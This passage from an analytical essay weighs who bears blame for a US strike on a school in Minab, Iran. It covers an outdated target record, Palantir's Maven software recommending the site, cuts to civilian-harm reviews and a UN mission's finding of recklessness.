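The military had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the old classification stayed in place.

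In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials said this left less time to finalise targets. The school site went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took a few minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why.

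Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. The officials said there was also a decision not to involve the group in planning. Its reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and it is uncertain whether the reviewers would have raised doubts about the school.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises an earlier CNN report that contains a more damaging claim. Officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date target intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If the officials are right, senior commanders knew about the general danger, though not necessarily about the danger to this school.

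Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows Maven was at fault. This and the officials' complaint can both be true, because people can rely too much on a program that is working as designed.

### The United Nations findings

The fact-finding mission's September report concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door explains the damage, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. These findings rule out an accident with the weapon, but they don't show that whoever aimed at the building knew it was a school.

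The mission found that the United States had not done "everything feasible" to verify that it was attacking a military target. The Los Angeles Times and the Times of Israel's *UN mission* both report the mission's finding that this failure went beyond negligence. *UN mission* also quotes the reason, which was that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission therefore classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It noted that the murals, school signs and playground were visible beforehand in publicly available material.

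The mission needed only reasonable grounds to believe its conclusions, a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Shalev adds that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it probably had to infer what American officers knew from what they could have seen.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The replies quoted in the press did not explain how a school came to be on the target list. The charge of bias is also hard to sustain because the same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

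### Was the approver misled or careless?

Nothing made public suggests that the approver knew the building was a school, so the Minab strike probably does not resemble Knowing. The Pentagon has not disclosed who gave the final approval or what that person saw, which would determine whether the strike resembles Misled or Careless.

The Minab strike resembles Careless only if the approver himself could have checked the target, as the officer in Careless could by opening a recent image within ten minutes. The evidence was easy to find, and the United States as a whole could certainly have made a check that revealed the school. But suppose the approver saw only a map reference, the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" and a tightly cropped picture of a roof, and had no way to call up anything else. He would then be in the position of the officer in Misled, however many commercial images existed.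 Even if he could have looked the site up in the main database, he would have found the same mistake.

If the file included a recent image, or a button that would open one, the case is closer to Careless. If the approver had received the warnings CNN described, he resembles the officer who notices that a nomination has no review date and decides not to look. All of these possibilities are consistent with the published accounts.

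The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it properly. The unnamed officials said instead that the site was on the list because of its old classification. These accounts could both be true. If there was a fresh report of a commander at the site, it would have made the years-old label look current, and the approver might reasonably have taken it as confirmation, but he would also have had to check the report itself.

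### Holding the approver responsible

Someone who thinks that whoever approves a strike answers for it needs to know who approved this one. American targeting traditionally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. With over a thousand targets to hit in a day, a senior commander could have authorised the whole list after subordinates had reviewed the entries one by one. In that case, the last human decision before the strike would have been to approve a list, and the person who made it may never have considered the school individually.

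On this view, that commander can still be held responsible, because he could have sent the list back and should have expected mistakes when approving a thousand targets at once. It would be much harder to argue that his signature absolved the subordinate who had looked at the school and approved it as a target.

There may also have been more than one chance to stop the attack. A photo caption published by Fox News describes two reported strikes about forty minutes apart. If that is right, an inquiry should ask whether anyone looked at the site between them, although the second missile may already have been on its way.

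Gewirth's principle relieves earlier contributors of responsibility when a later person causes the harm recklessly, and it requires that person to have been reckless himself. The UN mission's finding of recklessness doesn't establish this, because the mission was judging the United States. A country can be "aware" of a risk because an analyst noticed a wall in 2019 and a commander received a warning in 2026, even if somebody else chose the target.

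The approver may have been one of the commanders who reportedly ignored the warnings. On the broader reading of Gewirth's wording, his recklessness would then remove blame from the people who left the record uncorrected. It would also remove blame from any other commander who had ignored the same warnings an hour earlier, only because a colleague signed the list. That would be strange, since both commanders took the same risk for the same reason.

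### Passing the blame back

On the second view, if the approver was misled, the people who acted before him remain in the causal chain. Blaming any of them still requires showing that they were at fault, and the 2019 analyst probably was not, having seen the change and recorded it. Unless the analyst knew that the remarks would never reach the targeting database, the fault lies with whoever ran two systems that did not share such a warning, or with anyone who read the remarks and did not update the classification.

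The commanders who reportedly ignored the warnings are much stronger candidates for blame, provided that they were not also the approvers. If they knew the target intelligence was out of date and let other officers approve strikes without telling them, they withheld the one fact that would have made those officers look again. That is close to the case of the commander who conceals a known error rate, and it is the closest thing to deception at Minab. But the account of ignored warnings comes from a second-hand report citing unnamed officials, and the warnings may have been too vague to be much help to anyone reviewing a particular building.

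Palantir's first claim, that it isn't responsible for the data, is mainly about how duties are divided between the company and the government. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts supported the claim, telling the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. A contract can settle who pays for an error, but Palantir might still deserve some blame if it knew that officers were relying on Maven to catch outdated records and didn't correct their misunderstanding. It has employees inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so it may have had a chance to learn this, but there is no public evidence that it did.

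After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but not that the company was wrong to leave it out before. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

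### Several people at fault

Under the shared view, the approver and several others can be to blame at once, but blaming each of them requires evidence about that party. The table lists the main candidates other than the approver. The accounts of conduct in the second column come from unnamed officials, except for Palantir's position, which the company has described publicly.

| Who | Reported conduct | What would decide how much blame they deserve |
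|---|---|---|
| Whoever maintained the target record | Left the old classification in place for years | Whether reviewing it was their job, and whether they had time to do it |
| Senior commanders | Ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence | What the warnings said, and whether the commanders passed them on |
| Whoever kept the civilian-harm team out of planning | Removed a routine review | Whether a review would have identified the school |
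| Hegseth | Cut the civilian-harm teams by about 90% | What he knew about the risk, and what he put in the teams' place |
| Centcom staff who used Maven | Expected it to flag stale intelligence | Whether training or a superior had given them that idea |
| Palantir | Supplied software that did not catch the error, and says catching it was not its responsibility | Whether it knew what the staff expected |

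No civilian-harm review took place, and either of two decisions could have prevented it: cutting Centcom's team from ten specialists to one, or leaving the team out. At an hour per site, the remaining specialist would have needed about 25 working weeks to review a thousand targets, while the old team would have needed two and a half. But even ten specialists wouldn't have reviewed the school if they had been left out. If either decision was enough to prevent a review, and a review would have saved the school, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each decision a score of 1/2. That lower score doesn't excuse either decision-maker, because if each could escape blame by pointing to the other's decision, nobody would answer for the missing review.

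If a review would have missed the school anyway, the people who removed the review did not contribute to these deaths. They could still be to blame for exposing civilians to greater risk. Someone whose job was to map civilian life around a target would probably have noticed the school's murals and playground, but only if that person looked at images of the right building.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

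The view that nobody may be blameworthy fits the published facts least well of the four. In the imaginary August strike, the record had been wrong for three months and its next review was a month away. At Minab, the school had been operating since 2016, and an analyst had noted the changes by 2019. The military also knew about this kind of danger, since the previous administration had built up its civilian-harm teams after the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021. For nobody to be at fault, there would have to be a good reason why the record had stayed wrong for years despite all this.

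The view may still be right about particular people. An approver who was misled did nothing wrong, and neither did a crew that fired at the coordinates it was given. Some of the record-keepers may have had thousands of more urgent entries. The failures also span several years and offices, so no one person may have done anything as bad as the result.

Criminal law might hold no one responsible even if the moral blame is clear. The mission, which cannot bring charges itself, based its finding of a war crime on recklessness. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular officer was aware of the risk, and would need a court that accepts recklessness as enough.

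Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened at Minab, but the investigating general had already interviewed service members involved in the strike and delivered findings by April. Cohen's sources say that Centcom has since allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews revealed. The relatives therefore don't know what happened at least partly because of a decision to keep the findings secret. This is different from a responsibility gap in practice, which they would face if nobody could ever establish what happened, whether or not anyone was to blame.

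### Who was supposed to check

Everyone who handled the Minab target could have believed that checking it was somebody else's job. An analyst who logs a change may assume that the database staff will act on it. The database staff may expect targeting officers to look at recent images before a strike. Some of those officers expected Maven to flag anything out of date, while Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility. A commander at the end would have seen a target that had apparently passed every earlier check, and might not have known that some of those checks had not happened.

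Adding more people to such a process can make it less safe, especially when nobody has been told which check is theirs. As an invented example, suppose that five people handle a target and that each, working alone and carefully, would catch a mistaken record 60% of the time. If their checks are independent, all five will miss it only about 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because there are four others, and catches it only 10% of the time, all five will miss it 59% of the time. One careful person would miss it 40% of the time.

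Relying on a colleague's check is often reasonable, as when a surgeon trusts the laboratory to have labelled a blood sample, but it excuses a person only if he had good reason to think the colleague would make the check. Centcom staff who had learned in training that Maven checked the age of its intelligence had such a reason, and the blame would move to whoever taught them that. Staff who merely assumed that Maven did this had a much weaker excuse. The same applies to the approver. If procedure guaranteed him a recent image review and someone skipped it without telling him, he was misled about the review as well as about the school. Without that guarantee, he had less reason to treat the school's label as settled.

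The people who designed the process had the best chance to prevent this confusion, by assigning one person to confirm each building's current use and holding the strike until that person answered. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone had that job at Minab. If someone did, an inquiry can ask why the check failed. If not, the designers are at fault for leaving it out, even if every officer followed orders.

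Palantir's new functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. But the belief that the software will catch what people have missed contributed to the strike, and the new functions could encourage it. To avoid that, Centcom would have to tell its officers which errors Maven can detect and name the person who must still look at the building.
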